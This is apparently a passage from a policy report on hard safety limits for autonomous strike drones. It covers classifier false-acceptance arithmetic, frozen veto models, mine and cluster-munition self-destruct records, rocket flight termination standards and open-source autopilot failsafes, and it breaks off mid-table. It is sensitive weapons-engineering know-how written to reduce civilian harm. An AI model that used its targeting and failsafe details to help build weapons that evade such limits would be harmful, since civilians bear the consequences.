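A typical classifier calculates a score z for each class it knows and turns the scores into percentages that add up to 100:

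p_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_n))

Suppose a drone's model has three classes: armored vehicle, truck and car. For a picture of a tank, it gives them scores of 6, 1 and 0, which convert to 99 percent confidence in "armored vehicle". The drone then flies over a combine harvester, which appeared in none of the training pictures, and the scores are 1, −4 and −5. Each score is 5 lower, but the percentages depend only on the differences between scores, so the model again assigns 99 percent confidence to "armored vehicle". That percentage reflects how much better "armored vehicle" fits than "truck" or "car", not whether the object resembles any armored vehicle in the training data.

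Some models score each class separately, so an unfamiliar object, such as a harvester, can get a low score for every class. It often will, but nothing ensures this, because training adjusted the scores only for the pictures it included. Developers can also add a class for "other" objects, which helps with objects similar to the examples they thought to include. SIPRI noted in 2017, when developers still used learned recognition only in experiments, that it is uncertain how such a system will react to inputs very different from its training data.

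Confidence scores can be misleading even when the objects are familiar. In a test where half the pictures show armored vehicles, 90 percent of the objects with a certain score may be armored vehicles. In a town where only one vehicle in 400 is armored, most objects with that score could be cars. A higher threshold for attack reduces false acceptances but also makes the drone miss more real targets. Developers also need to retest the threshold after each update, because retraining can change which objects score above it.

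### Two thousand cars and five armored vehicles

Suppose a search passes 2,000 civilian vehicles and 5 armored vehicles, and the recognition model only records which ones it would accept as targets. If it accepts 90 percent of the armored vehicles and 0.1 percent of the civilian ones, it will accept on average 4.5 armored vehicles and 2 civilian ones. About 31 percent of its acceptances will then be wrong, even though it correctly rejects 99.9 percent of the civilian vehicles.

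With N_c civilian vehicles, N_t real targets, a false acceptance rate f and a detection rate d, the wrong share is

f·N_c / (f·N_c + d·N_t)

After an update that raises f to 0.3 percent, the model wrongly accepts 6 civilian vehicles, so 6 of its 10.5 acceptances, or 57 percent, are wrong. The whitelist entry is still "armored vehicle", and the developers might describe the change as a fall in accuracy on civilian vehicles from 99.9 to 99.7 percent.

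The example drone makes only one attack. If it meets the vehicles in random order and attacks the first one it accepts, its chance of hitting a civilian vehicle is slightly below these shares, about 28 percent before the update and 55 percent after.

The share of a drone's attacks that are wrong depends even more on where it flies than on the update, so any estimate of that share must specify the area. Over an evacuated strip with 20 abandoned civilian vehicles and the same 5 targets, 0.4 percent of attacks are wrong before the update and 1.3 percent after it. A limit on area can therefore prevent more wrong attacks than several rounds of better training, as long as the permitted area has little civilian traffic.

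A specification also has to state whether the error rate is per vehicle or per picture. At ten pictures a second, a car in view for five seconds appears in 50 pictures. If each picture had an independent 0.1 percent chance of a false acceptance, the chance of falsely accepting the car at least once would be 4.9 percent (1 − 0.999^50). Successive pictures of the same car look alike, so the errors are not independent and the real figure would be lower, but it could still be many times 0.1 percent.

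### A second sensor and a frozen veto

Suppose a second check must also approve each object, and on its own it passes 90 percent of armored vehicles and 5 percent of civilian ones. How much the check helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the recognition model.

| Arrangement | Wrong share before the update | Wrong share after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition model alone | 31% | 57% |
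| With a second check whose errors are independent | 2% | 7% |
| With a second check that passes half of the model's wrong acceptances | 20% | 43% |

Adding a second check lowers the share of armored vehicles the drone detects from 90 to 81 percent in both arrangements. The last row shows the risk of assuming that the two checks make errors independently. A large tractor with a hot engine can resemble an armored vehicle in an ordinary picture, in infrared and in shape. A radar-homing receiver would be more independent of a camera, since a tractor doesn't transmit radar signals, but it would limit the drone to attacking radars.

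Both sensors have to agree before the drone attacks. IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) shows that a manufacturer can also combine sensors to widen the range of targets. The weapon has a radar-homing seeker for targets that transmit, and IAI advertises that it can also strike targets that do not, which the camera makes possible. Janes' *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition* says the camera guidance keeps a human in the loop, but IAI's brochure also advertises automatic search and engagement of targets "of all types".

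The second check can instead be another classifier that looks at the same pictures and can only veto an attack. The developers freeze it while the main model changes, so its mistakes stay the same from one update to the next. Testers can then find them once, and commanders can learn them. But if the developers trained both models on the same pictures, the models probably share many errors.

The only hard limit is what the frozen model achieves on its own. If a faulty update accepted every vehicle it saw, the frozen model in the example would still pass 100 of the 2,000 civilian vehicles, or 5 percent. To keep the wrong share below 5 percent even then, the frozen model could falsely accept no more than about one civilian vehicle in 8,400. By the rule used for the 3,000 error-free flights, showing this with 95 percent confidence would require testing the model on about 25,000 different civilian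 vehicles without an error. The developers would do this testing once per frozen model instead of every three weeks.

The frozen model should have to confirm that an object is an armored vehicle before the weapon can attack it. Some designers would prefer the model to look for protected objects, such as ambulances, and block the attack when it finds one. The advocacy group Article 36 opposes this, arguing that the law presumes objects to be civilian unless there is evidence to the contrary, while such a detector protects only the civilian objects on its list. A harvester that isn't on the list could still be attacked.

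A frozen model also goes out of date. It may reject tanks with new camouflage or under the first snow, and soldiers whose attacks it keeps blocking will want to get rid of it. The developers will have to replace it, perhaps once or twice a year, and repeat the full test each time.

### Excluding people

Removing infantry from the whitelist is simple to specify, and the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons triggered by people would require it. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) explains that a weapon can find people only through "proxy indicators" such as contours or gestures. These don't show who is a civilian. SIPRI found that the robotic sentry guns of 2017 could recognize a human but not distinguish a civilian from a soldier. The only system it knew of that could detect surrender, South Korea's SGR-A1, did so by recognizing raised arms. Excluding infantry makes a weapon less useful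 militarily, since soldiers on foot are usually lawful targets and do much of the fighting.

If people are excluded only by being left off the whitelist, an update can undermine the exclusion by causing the recognition model to label a group of people as a vehicle. Measuring size is more reliable. A person is much smaller than any armored vehicle, so a monitor could refuse every object below a minimum length and height, much as BONUS rejects objects that are too low. The monitor would need the distance to the object to calculate its real size, and it would have to measure that size without relying on the recognition model. Some drones have the hardware to measure distance. The Russian swarm drone that the Institute for the Study of War described in 2025 reportedly carries a laser rangefinder.

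Such a check could protect a person standing alone in a field, whichever version of the recognition model the drone is running. It would not protect the passengers of a bus, because a bus can be as long as a tank, or people standing next to a vehicle that the drone may attack.

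## Self-destruction and self-deactivation: the record of mines and cluster munitions

A drone that finds nothing on its whitelist still carries a live charge when its search ends. Armies have long had the same problem with mines and cluster munitions, which are shells, rockets or bombs that scatter smaller explosive charges called submunitions or bomblets. In 1996, governments set a legal maximum failure rate for some mines. Clearance teams in Kuwait and Lebanon have counted the mines and bomblets that failed to self-destruct.

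### Ten percent after 30 days, one in a thousand after 120

The limits are in *Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), usually called Amended Protocol II, which is part of the convention under which the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons are held. It defines three ways for a munition to become harmless by itself. A *self-destruction* mechanism destroys the munition. A *self-neutralization* mechanism makes it inoperable but leaves it intact. *Self-deactivation* means the munition stops working because a component it needs, such as a battery, has irreversibly run out. Only self-destruction gets rid of the explosive, so a deminer still has to remove a mine with a dead battery.

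At most 10 percent of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and at most one in a thousand may still function as a mine after 120 days. These limits apply to anti-personnel mines delivered by artillery, rockets or aircraft, and to hand-laid ones outside marked and guarded areas.

Suppose an army scatters 10,000 of these mines and all of them activate. Up to 1,000 may be left after 30 days, but only 10 may still work after 120. If the self-destruction mechanism only just meets its limit, the batteries have to disable at least 990 of the remaining 1,000:

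0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001

If only 1 percent of 10,000 mines fail to self-destruct, 100 are left, and the second limit allows a tenth of those to outlast their batteries. Two mediocre mechanisms can therefore meet a strict limit together, as long as they don't fail for the same reason. A battery that dies early is a fairly harmless shared fault, because it can stop an electronic self-destruction mechanism but also disables the mine.

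The Protocol requires manufacturers to design and build mines to these figures. It doesn't prescribe a test or require anyone to count failures in the field. Remotely delivered anti-vehicle mines need comparable mechanisms only "to the extent feasible", and the Protocol sets no figures for them.

### Why the cluster munition treaty has no failure rate

The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions takes a different approach. It bans cluster munitions but exempts a munition that meets five conditions, which British law reproduces in *Definition of cluster munition and related terms* (2010):

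- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
- Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

These conditions describe weapons such as the sensor-fuzed shells BONUS and SMArt 155, which carry two submunitions each. During the negotiations, some states wanted to exempt any bomblet with a self-destruction mechanism, or any with a failure rate below 1 percent. The final text included neither exemption, and Norwegian People's Aid, a humanitarian organization that clears mines, says a study of one bomblet informed that decision.

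Limiting the number of submunitions also limits the damage when the mechanisms fail. If 10 percent fail, nine submunitions leave about one dud on average, while a full load of 7,728 bomblets from an American rocket launcher leaves about 770. Even with a 1 percent failure rate, the full load would leave about 77.

### Counting duds in Lebanon

The bomblet in that study was the Israeli M85. One artillery shell releases 49 of them, each weighing about 300 grams. They should explode on impact, and if the impact fuze fails, a burning delay should set off the charge a few seconds later. The manufacturer claimed a dud rate of less than 1 percent, according to Ynetnews. British commanders who used the M85 in Iraq in 2003 assumed a rate of 0.74 percent.

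*M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) examined places in southern Lebanon that Israel had shelled in 2006. Israel had not released its firing data, so the researchers worked out the number of bomblets from the empty shells and base sections on the ground. A clearance team searched the surface and the soil for duds. The researchers also counted one dud that had killed a goat and those that the Lebanese army had already removed from known positions.

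| Site | Shells that opened normally | Bomblets | Duds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBU 804 | At most 4 | 196 | 19 | At least 9.6% |
| CBU 805 | 3 | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| CBU 601 Alpha | 1 | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

These rates leave out shells that opened too low or hit the ground unopened. Three such shells at the last site left another 43 duds, so a farmer there would have faced 49 duds from 196 bomblets, or 25 percent.

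The sample is biased in the other direction, toward higher failure rates, because the researchers heard only about places where someone had found duds. If the true failure rate were 1 percent, about 61 percent of shells would leave no duds (0.99^49 ≈ 0.61) and might never enter the sample. The rest would leave about 1.3 duds each, which would look like a failure rate of 2.6 percent. This bias alone cannot turn 1 percent into 10. But eight shells are a small sample, and another clearance organization estimated only 1.5 to 3 percent at a different site, though it recommended a more thorough search. Inter Press Service gives a range of 5 to 10 percent from independent studies. The exact rate is uncertain, but it was probably at least several times the manufacturer's figure.

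### A backup that tests hardly used

In 2006, Norway fired 9,408 M85 bomblets onto hard gravel and found 104 duds, or 1.1 percent. The low rate was mostly due to the impact fuze. The backup self-destruction mechanism could act only on the 35 bomblets that had armed and hit the ground without exploding. It worked on 26 of them, or 74 percent. Without it, the dud rate would have been 1.4 percent.

The other 95 duds had never armed, and the M85's backup cannot work until the bomblet has armed. The backup also uses the same detonator as the impact fuze, so a bad detonator disables both. A backup that depends on the same parts as the primary mechanism cannot reduce failures by much, however well made it is.

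On soft ground, more bomblets would have depended on the backup. If the impact fuze failed on 20 percent of armed bomblets and the backup still worked 74 percent of the time, about 5 percent of all bomblets would remain as armed duds, in addition to the 1 percent that never armed.

However, most of the ground in Lebanon was hard too, so ground hardness doesn't explain the higher dud rates there. King and colleagues found bomblets that had been damaged as they left the shell or had collided in the air. In the Norwegian tests, a stronger propellant charge made shells spin faster and raised the dud rate to about 1.5 percent, and some Israeli guns can fire an even stronger charge. Age, storage and mistakes by gun crews can also cause failures. About half the duds in Lebanon from shells that opened normally were fully armed, so both fuzes had failed. The study does not establish how much each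 cause contributed to the tenfold difference.

### American mines in Kuwait

The main evidence on mines comes from *Military Operations* (2002), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. American forces used about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War, nearly all of them Gator mines dropped by aircraft. The mines were designed to destroy themselves after 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. The Pentagon said this mechanism was 99.99 percent reliable, which implies about 12 failures, but a contractor clearing one of seven sectors in Kuwait reported 1,977.

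The Pentagon replied that the contractor's data were unreliable. The contractor had reported 746 duds of one artillery-delivered anti-tank mine, although American forces had fired only 432 mines of that type, so there is a serious error somewhere in the records. Excluding all 746 still leaves 1,231 duds, about a hundred times as many as the Pentagon's figure implies. The Pentagon offered no alternative count, and its own program manager had visited the contractor and judged its record-keeping thorough and accurate.

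An Army field manual also contradicts the figure of 99.99 percent. According to GAO, the manual puts the self-destruct failure rate of scatterable mines at 2 to 5 percent. The Pentagon bases its figure on proving-ground tests of almost 67,000 mines, which left no *live* mines. A mine that failed to explode but could no longer function would not count as a failure in that figure.

The same distinction matters for the treaty limits, which did not exist in 1991. The 1,977 reported duds were 1.7 percent of all the mines used, well below the first limit of 10 percent, although there must have been more duds in the other sectors and in Iraq. The second limit would have allowed about 118 working mines after 120 days. Nobody established how many of the duds still worked, though some of the contractor's staff believed they had seen Gator mines explode without an apparent trigger more than a year after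 the war. The count is strong evidence against the Pentagon's figure, but it doesn't show that the mines would have exceeded the treaty limits.

American bomblets without self-destruction mechanisms failed more often. The Pentagon had expected 2 to 4 percent to fail, but one of its documents put the rate for the M77 rocket bomblet at 10 to 20 percent. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1993) reports that American submunitions killed at least 25 American service members.

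### Less lasting harm, or permission to use more?

Defenders of these mechanisms point out that a mine without one can remain dangerous for decades, while a mechanism that fails 10 percent of the time still removes nine mines out of ten. In Lebanon, the M85 also left far fewer duds than the older American bomblets. The UN-backed coordination center there considered 25 percent a realistic failure rate for all types together.

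Critics reply that the promise of a low failure rate makes commanders more willing to use the weapon. Britain fired 102,802 M85 bomblets in Iraq in 2003, mostly around Basra. At the assumed failure rate, about 760 would have been duds. A bomb-disposal expert who worked there recalled two to four duds per shell, which would mean roughly 4,000 to 8,000 in total. It is unknown whether the British would have fired fewer shells if they had expected that many duds.

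If a mechanism reduces the dud rate from 25 to 10 percent, an army that fires two and a half times as many bomblets leaves as many duds as before. If it prevents only a fifth of the duds, as in the Norwegian test, firing 25 percent more bomblets cancels the benefit. There is also evidence that soldiers do not always trust self-destruct mechanisms. According to a former Pentagon official quoted by Human Rights Watch, a critic of these mines, many officers said they would never use scatterable mines in their own area of operations, even self-destructing ones.

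Defenders of self-destruction mechanisms have the better argument about mines, but critics have the better argument about bomblets. A mine normally stays in working order until its time runs out, so the mechanism acts on almost every mine. A bomblet needs the mechanism only if it fails to explode as intended, and the fault that caused the failure may also have disabled the mechanism.

### Treaties that states have left

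The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans anti-personnel mines, whether or not they self-destruct. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left it since 2025, citing the threat from Russia. Poland's withdrawal, the last of the five, took effect on 20 February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Ukraine says it has suspended the treaty during the war, but Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not permit this. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports at least 6,929 deaths and injuries in 2025, the highest total since 2020. That total comes from the campaigners' annual Landmine Monitor and includes casualties from other explosive remnants of war, so it is weak evidence about self-destructing mines.

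Lithuania has also left the cluster munition convention, after giving notice in September 2024. Norwegian People's Aid reissued the M85 study in response to renewed claims of low failure rates (*Notice of Re-Release*). *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (Yusupov, 2026) describes further threats of cluster munition procurement and proliferation.

The United States has joined neither convention, and its policy changes with the administration. In 2020 it allowed self-destructing anti-personnel mines worldwide, and in 2022 it restricted all anti-personnel mines to Korea. The Pentagon moved to reverse that restriction in December 2025. The latest Landmine Monitor lists the United States as a possible user of anti-personnel mines, according to Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel*.

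These changes make Amended Protocol II more important. The five states that left the Ottawa Convention are still parties to the Protocol, and the Dutch Treaty Database also lists Ukraine and the United States as parties. The Monitor reports that Ukraine has dropped 3D-printed mines from drones. The Protocol counts mines dropped from aircraft as remotely delivered, so an anti-personnel mine dropped from a drone would need both self-destruction and self-deactivation to comply.

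### What a drone can copy from a mine

A strike drone isn't a mine, so none of these numbers applies to it. The December 2025 draft from Geneva set no failure rate, but a specification can. It might require that, of the drones that end a search without attacking, at most 10 percent still hold an intact charge after an hour and at most one in a thousand can still explode after a day.

A mine's clock and battery do not depend on how it recognizes a target. Likewise, a drone's self-destruct or self-deactivation mechanism should have its own clock and power, independent of its guidance. It should also share as few parts as possible with the system that sets off the charge in an attack, because the M85's backup still relied on the arming sequence and the detonator even though it worked independently of the impact. Self-deactivation works only if the charge cannot explode without electricity, since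 a charge that a knock can set off is still dangerous after the battery runs out.

A drone that finishes its search undamaged resembles a mine whose time has run out. One that crashes because of jamming or a broken propeller is more like a bomblet, since the crash may also break the mechanism. Testers should therefore report the two cases separately and include enough crashes. Otherwise they will repeat the Norwegian result, in which thousands of successes provided little evidence about the backup.

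An army can record where it laid a minefield, as the Protocol requires, though American aircraft flew more than 35 Gator missions in 1991 without reporting or recording them, and American units later drove into the mines. A drone moves, so it may come down kilometers from its planned area, and its charge may be over a street when the self-destruct timer expires. Rocket ranges have safety officers who can decide when to destroy a vehicle, but nobody can do this for a jammed drone. If an interlock correctly blocks self-destruction on 15 percent of these flights, the drone exceeds a 10 percent failure limit even when every part works. The specification has to define whether those flights count as failures. Even if they don't, self-deactivation could fail on no more than about one in 150 of the intact charges to meet the limit of one in a thousand of all charges.

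A mine also keeps the same design for its whole life, so a test result stays useful until the mine's parts age. On a drone, if the updated software starts the self-destruction clock, an update can change the failure rate without any change to the mechanism. The clock should therefore start at launch, like the clock for the search limit.

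## Flight termination systems on rockets and test ranges

Large rockets carry a *flight termination system*, which is separate from the guidance system and ends the flight if the rocket endangers people. A mine's self-destruction timer, by contrast, runs whether or not anything has gone wrong. A flight termination system is the closest thing in regular use to a hard limit on a strike drone, because it has to work however badly the guidance fails.

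The main standard for flight termination systems is the Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), also known as RCC 319. The American military test ranges wrote it with NASA, the Department of Energy and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches. Sweden's Esrange range follows the same standard with minor changes, according to SSC's *Esrange FTS Range Approval Process*.

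Under the standard, a range needs a termination system and ways to track the vehicle and receive data on its condition. Termination may mean cutting open a rocket's tanks, shutting off its fuel, or setting an aircraft's control surfaces so that it cannot glide. Nobody can reverse termination once it has begun. The wreckage must land where it does not endanger any protected area.

### From an officer's console to a computer on board

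In the older arrangement, a safety crew on the ground watches the tracking data, and an officer sends a radio command to end the flight. The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Support systems* (2012) requires this arrangement to have two independent sources of position data, at least one of which must not depend on the vehicle's guidance. The need for this rule was clear in a 2011 test that O'Callaghan describes in *Aerospace America*, when an unarmed Minuteman missile left California and flew east over land instead of west over the Pacific. Two guidance sources disagreed about where it was going, and officials at the base destroyed it.

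A NASA manager told O'Callaghan that an officer typically needs three to five seconds to decide whether to terminate a flight, while an onboard computer needs milliseconds. When a Titan IV rocket lost control about 40 seconds after launch in 1998, the termination command came at 45 seconds. The example drone would fly 125 meters in five seconds.

In 2017 a SpaceX Falcon 9 flew from Cape Canaveral with an autonomous flight termination system, and for the first time no safety officer stood by to destroy the rocket by radio. An onboard system keeps working when the rocket passes over the horizon, and it does not depend on ground equipment. That same year, a programming error in ground equipment cut off the data from a healthy Electron rocket on its first flight, and a safety officer destroyed the rocket. Only an autonomous system could work on a jammed drone, because an officer cannot reach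 the drone by radio.

### A fixed program and a file of mission rules

An autonomous termination unit runs a core program that reads the vehicle's position, compares it with a set of rules and triggers termination if the vehicle breaks one. Each flight's rules are in a separate file, the *mission data load*. They include boundaries, times and gates (openings in a boundary that the vehicle may pass through only if it is flying normally). The core program can stay the same for years while the file changes with every route. NASA tested a core program of this kind on an Electron rocket in January 2023 and released it for other organizations to adapt.

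The Range Commanders Council requires independent reviewers to verify flight termination software before production, and the range's safety office to approve it. Every later modification goes through the same process. The software may not contain undocumented features, and its developers must show how it behaves if a memory bit flips, the clock slows down or a flood of meaningless data arrives.

The safety office decides for each mission, vehicle and range whether the autonomous unit may replace the radio command. Before launch, staff must be able to verify remotely that the unit holds the right program and mission data. On commercial launches, the FAA also reviews the operator's arrangements for ending a flight before it grants a license.

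Before each flight of the example drone, the commander would supply the boundary and the 720 seconds. Guidance updates would not change the core program or the file, so engineers could examine the program thoroughly once, and an officer could check the file on a map in a few minutes.

Verifying the file catches a corrupted or outdated one, but not a mistake that the officer approved. At the latitude of Zaporizhzhia, a longitude error of 0.1 degrees moves a boundary by about 7.5 km, and the drone would enforce the misplaced boundary. A second officer should therefore compare the coordinates in the drone, not those on the planning form, with the approved area.

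### What 0.999 at 95 percent confidence means

RCC 319 requires a predicted reliability of at least 0.999 with 95 percent confidence. An older FAA rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) has the same figure. Demonstrating this reliability by trials alone would take about 3,000 terminations without a failure, by the same calculation as for the 3,000 error-free drone flights.

Destroying 3,000 rockets to test a safety device is impractical, so the standard treats the requirement as met if the designer follows its design rules, tests the components and checks the whole system before flight. The reliability figure is therefore a prediction from design and component tests rather than a measurement from actual terminations.

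Redundancy provides much of a termination system's reliability. Suppose a vehicle has two complete termination chains, each with its own battery and cables, and each fails 3 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, both chains fail in 0.09 percent of cases (0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009), which just meets the requirement. But if a single fault, such as a fire, disables both chains once in 500 flights, reliability cannot exceed 0.998, however good each chain is.

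For this reason, the standard calls for designers to mount the two chains apart and, where feasible, in different orientations. Two units running the same software can also fail together, since a software error can stop both. A separate circuit that ends the flight when the processors stop working can reduce this risk.

Testers put each electronic component through 18 cycles of heat and cold before it flies, eight as an acceptance test and ten as burn-in to expose early failures. Sample units go through at least 24 cycles over a wider temperature range. A manufacturer that moves production or interrupts it for more than three years must requalify the component.

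The required reliability also depends on how much harm a failure could do. The FAA's *Agency Advisory Circular* (2025), a draft published for comment, measures this harm by *conditional expected casualties*, the average number of people a failure would kill or seriously injure. If this number is above 0.01 in areas the operator does not control, the operator needs a highly reliable system. Between 0.001 and 0.01, the draft proposes a reliability of 0.900 at 95 percent confidence, equivalent to 29 trials without a failure. Below 0.001, FAA rules require no such system.

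A specification for strike drones could use a similar scale. If one in ten explosions outside the permitted area killed or seriously injured one person, the figure would be 0.1, ten times the threshold for the strictest class. The looser class might be defensible over a wide evacuated strip, where a drone that left the permitted area would probably not reach anyone.

### Starship broke up about 40 seconds late

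On 20 April 2023, SpaceX launched its Starship rocket for the first time with its Super Heavy booster. In a letter to the company, the FAA (2023) writes that the vehicle left its expected trajectory and that the autonomous system issued a destruct command. Starship broke up only after "an unexpected delay". O'Callaghan puts the delay at about 40 seconds, during which the rocket tumbled intact.

SpaceX's statement, as reproduced by Tesla Oracle, says that all the detonators fired as expected and that the vehicle broke up 237 seconds after engine ignition. A 40-second delay between command and breakup would put the command at about 197 seconds. This fits the video, in which Charlie Garcia, an engineer at another space company, noticed gas venting just after three minutes. The FAA's letter also places the delay after the command, and it is better evidence than Insurance Journal (2023), which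 reports that the command itself came 40 seconds late.

The FAA did not publish the investigation report, so the best public explanation of the cause comes from Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive. He said the explosives took far too long to rupture the tanks and the rocket needed a much longer detonating cord. Garcia also thought the charge was too weak for a vehicle of that size. The atmosphere probably helped tear the rocket apart.

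SpaceX says it "enhanced and requalified" the flight termination system. The FAA's 63 corrective actions included more analysis and testing of the system and more control over design changes. The system ended the second flight, that November, "per flight safety rules", according to an FAA statement quoted by MyRGV.

Most ranges accept a delay of up to 250 milliseconds between the command and the termination action. Starship's detonators may well have met that limit, but the vehicle took about 40 seconds to break up. The computer had detected the deviation and sent the command, so a record of its decisions would have shown a success. At 25 m/s, a 250-millisecond delay adds about 6 meters to the margin needed inside a boundary, and a 40-second delay adds a kilometer.

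Testers of a hard limit therefore have to measure the time until the charge is safe or the drone has stopped flying, using the same airframe the limit will be installed on. RCC 319 warns that components qualified for one vehicle are not necessarily qualified for another. This matters for modules sold for many airframes, because a control-surface setting that brings down one drone may leave another gliding.

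### Missiles and drones on test ranges

Missiles carry termination systems when they fly on military test ranges, according to *Flight Termination System*, a page by PSEMC, which makes parts for these systems. RCC 319 also has rules for remotely piloted vehicles. A drone without an autopilot must become unable to glide when it loses its control link. One that flies itself needs a dedicated termination link, and if it loses that link, it must stay within the evacuated area. Crewed aircraft converted into targets need an independent termination path that the ordinary control link cannot override.

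Test ranges have good reason to end a flight when the radio link is lost, because the safety crew can no longer intervene. At the front, a lost link usually means that the enemy is jamming, so a combat drone with the same rule would come down whenever the jamming worked. A receiver that accepts a destruct command would also give the enemy another signal to imitate. Armies therefore have strong reasons to leave the radio-controlled part of the termination system out of combat versions.

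There is little public evidence on which weapons keep their flight termination equipment when they are fielded. RCC 319 governs flights on ranges and does not require an army to keep the equipment in the weapons it fields. A buyer who has seen a termination system work in a test should therefore ask whether the production version contains it, and write the answer into the contract. Some combat weapons, such as Harpy and Brimstone, end their own flights when they find no target. An autonomous termination unit could also stay in the combat version, because it needs no radio link.

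### What a range has that the front lacks

A range can bring a vehicle down because it has cleared people from the area below, though even for rockets that area is only partly cleared. ProPublica reports that Starship explosions in 2025 forced the FAA to close airspace with little or no warning, and that one plane with 283 people aboard ran low on fuel.

In 1996, a Chinese Long March 3B drifted off course after launch and crashed close to a village. The government reported six deaths, but independent reports suggest hundreds. Wayne Eleazer, a retired American officer, told O'Callaghan that the rocket had a termination system, but that China decided not to use it for fear of hitting valuable buildings near the launch site. Terminating a drone's flight over an inhabited city usually carries the same risk of hitting people or buildings below.

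Ranges also require reliable tracking of the vehicle. An autonomous termination unit must have at least two adequate, independent tracking sources, and neither may drop out for more than three seconds. A jammed drone may have no satellite position for its entire 12-minute search, so a monitor that applied the range's rule would end most flights under jamming instead of only preventing the weapon from arming.

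The number of flights differs just as much. In 2023, SpaceX was launching once or twice a week, whereas Russia reportedly launched 30 to 50 V2U drones a day in mid-2025. At 50 flights a day, or 18,250 a year, a limit that had to intervene on one flight in ten would fail about twice a year if its reliability were 0.999, and about 180 times if it were 0.900. An army would also have to achieve that reliability without preparing each drone as thoroughly as a rocket.

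The hardest condition to reproduce is an independent safety authority. On an American range, safety staff control the termination system and operate its consoles, and the organization flying the vehicle may not activate it without their approval. The range commander has final authority over safety and cannot transfer this responsibility to that organization. But independence does not guarantee strictness. ProPublica reports that after a Starship failure, the FAA neither suspended nor revoked SpaceX's license and allowed further tests over the same airspace.

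Operators normally have to give the safety office 30 days' notice of design reviews and tests. The example drone would have new guidance software before the 30 days were over. Ranges can work with this notice period because they approve the termination system, which rarely changes, and need to review a guidance update only if it could affect that system.

An army could copy this part of the arrangement by having an office outside both the fighting unit and the manufacturer review the core program once, with the power to reject it. The mission rules are harder to check independently, because the commander who wants the target destroyed also draws the boundary, often shortly before launch. A second officer can check the coordinates, but an officer who serves under the commander is in a poor position to object that the area is too large.

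## Safety features in open-source flight software, and how units change them

Before an army adds a termination unit to a cheap drone, the drone's flight software may already provide a geofence, a battery alarm and a command that ends the flight. Betaflight flies small FPV multirotors, while ArduPilot and PX4 can also fly a planned route without a pilot. All three are open source, and their developers wrote the safety features for hobbyists, racers and other civilian users. PX4's *Safety* gives the purpose as protecting nearby people and property, "and hopefully also your vehicle". None of the features described below restricts what a drone may attack.

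### Checks before the motors start

In these programs, *arming* means allowing the motors to turn, so the arming checks in a drone's manual concern its propellers. Weapons engineers use the word to mean making a charge ready to explode.

ArduPilot's *Pre-Arm Safety Checks* lists dozens of faults that keep the motors off, such as a missed calibration, an invalid fence, or two satellite receivers whose positions differ by 50 meters or more. One check compares a loaded script's checksum, a number calculated from the file's contents, with that of the expected version. The checks are meant to prevent crashes and fly-aways. Users can disable some of them, although ArduPilot warns them never to do so except on a test bench. A drone that passes every check is probably fit to fly, whether or not it carries a weapon.

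PX4 can also require permission from an external system before it starts the motors, according to PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*. This option is off by default. An army could use it to block a launch after the commander's approval has expired, but it would not affect a drone already in the air.

### Lost radio links and low batteries

When Betaflight 4.5 loses the radio signal, by default it waits 1.5 seconds, then stops the motors and lets the drone fall. GEPRC's *Emergency & FailSafe*, a drone maker's guide, explains that a drone without satellite positioning cannot find its way home and might fly away or drift into people if its motors kept running. Betaflight's *Failsafe* also describes a timed descent and an automatic flight home. It advises against the descent because the drone drifts with the wind and may land on someone while its propellers are turning.

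If it loses the radio signal, ArduPilot's fixed-wing version first circles to try to regain it, then returns to the launch point. On a multirotor, the user chooses between landing, returning and doing nothing, according to ArduPilot's *Radio Failsafe*. PX4 usually holds its position for a moment so that the pilot can notice the problem and override the response. If two faults occur together, PX4 applies the more severe response.

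PX4 can also compare the time needed to fly home with the flight time left in the battery, as in the earlier calculation of when the example drone must turn back. If PX4 has no estimate of the remaining flight time, this function never triggers and gives no warning. A monitor on a strike drone should instead treat missing information as a reason not to arm the charge.

ArduPilot's *Plane Failsafe Function* states that the ordinary failsafe does not detect when the aircraft is flying too far away, when the autopilot hardware has failed, or when the flight software is not working correctly. A hard limit has to hold in that last case, because a faulty update can stop the software from working correctly.

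### Fences and deliberate crashes

PX4's simplest geofence is a cylinder around the launch point, and users can also draw polygons. The fence triggers a response only after the drone has crossed it. The example drone needs 62.5 meters to brake, so it would stop at least that far outside the fence.

A newer PX4 feature adds a second boundary inside the first, so that the drone can stop or turn back in time. For a multirotor, PX4 recommends a margin between the two of at least the stopping distance, v²/2a, plus extra for wind and position error. This is the same stopping distance that defined the recoverable set in the simplex example. The user must enter the margin, and PX4 does not check whether it is wide enough. The second boundary is off by default, and some flight controllers do not support it.

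ArduPilot's *Advanced Failsafe Configuration* describes a feature much closer to a hard limit. The developers added it for the Outback Challenge, an Australian drone competition whose rules prioritized keeping aircraft inside a set block of airspace over saving them. When the feature is fully enabled, an aircraft that crosses the boundary dives into the ground, and nobody can reverse the maneuver. A second processor on the autopilot board also ends the flight if it loses contact with the main one, for example because the flight software crashed.

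The second processor responds when the software stops, but not when it keeps running with a wrong position. The boundary check is part of the flight stack, so an update to the stack can change it. The whole feature is off by default, and ArduPilot normally includes it only on boards with more memory. A $500 drone may not have such a board.

One option in this feature ends the flight immediately if the aircraft loses its satellite position and its ground link at the same time. That makes sense at a civilian competition, where the aircraft should come down before it leaves the permitted airspace, but at the front the likely cause of losing both is jamming.

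The table compares what these features offer with the first operating envelope for the example drone.

| Condition in the envelope | Nearest feature in the flight stack | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
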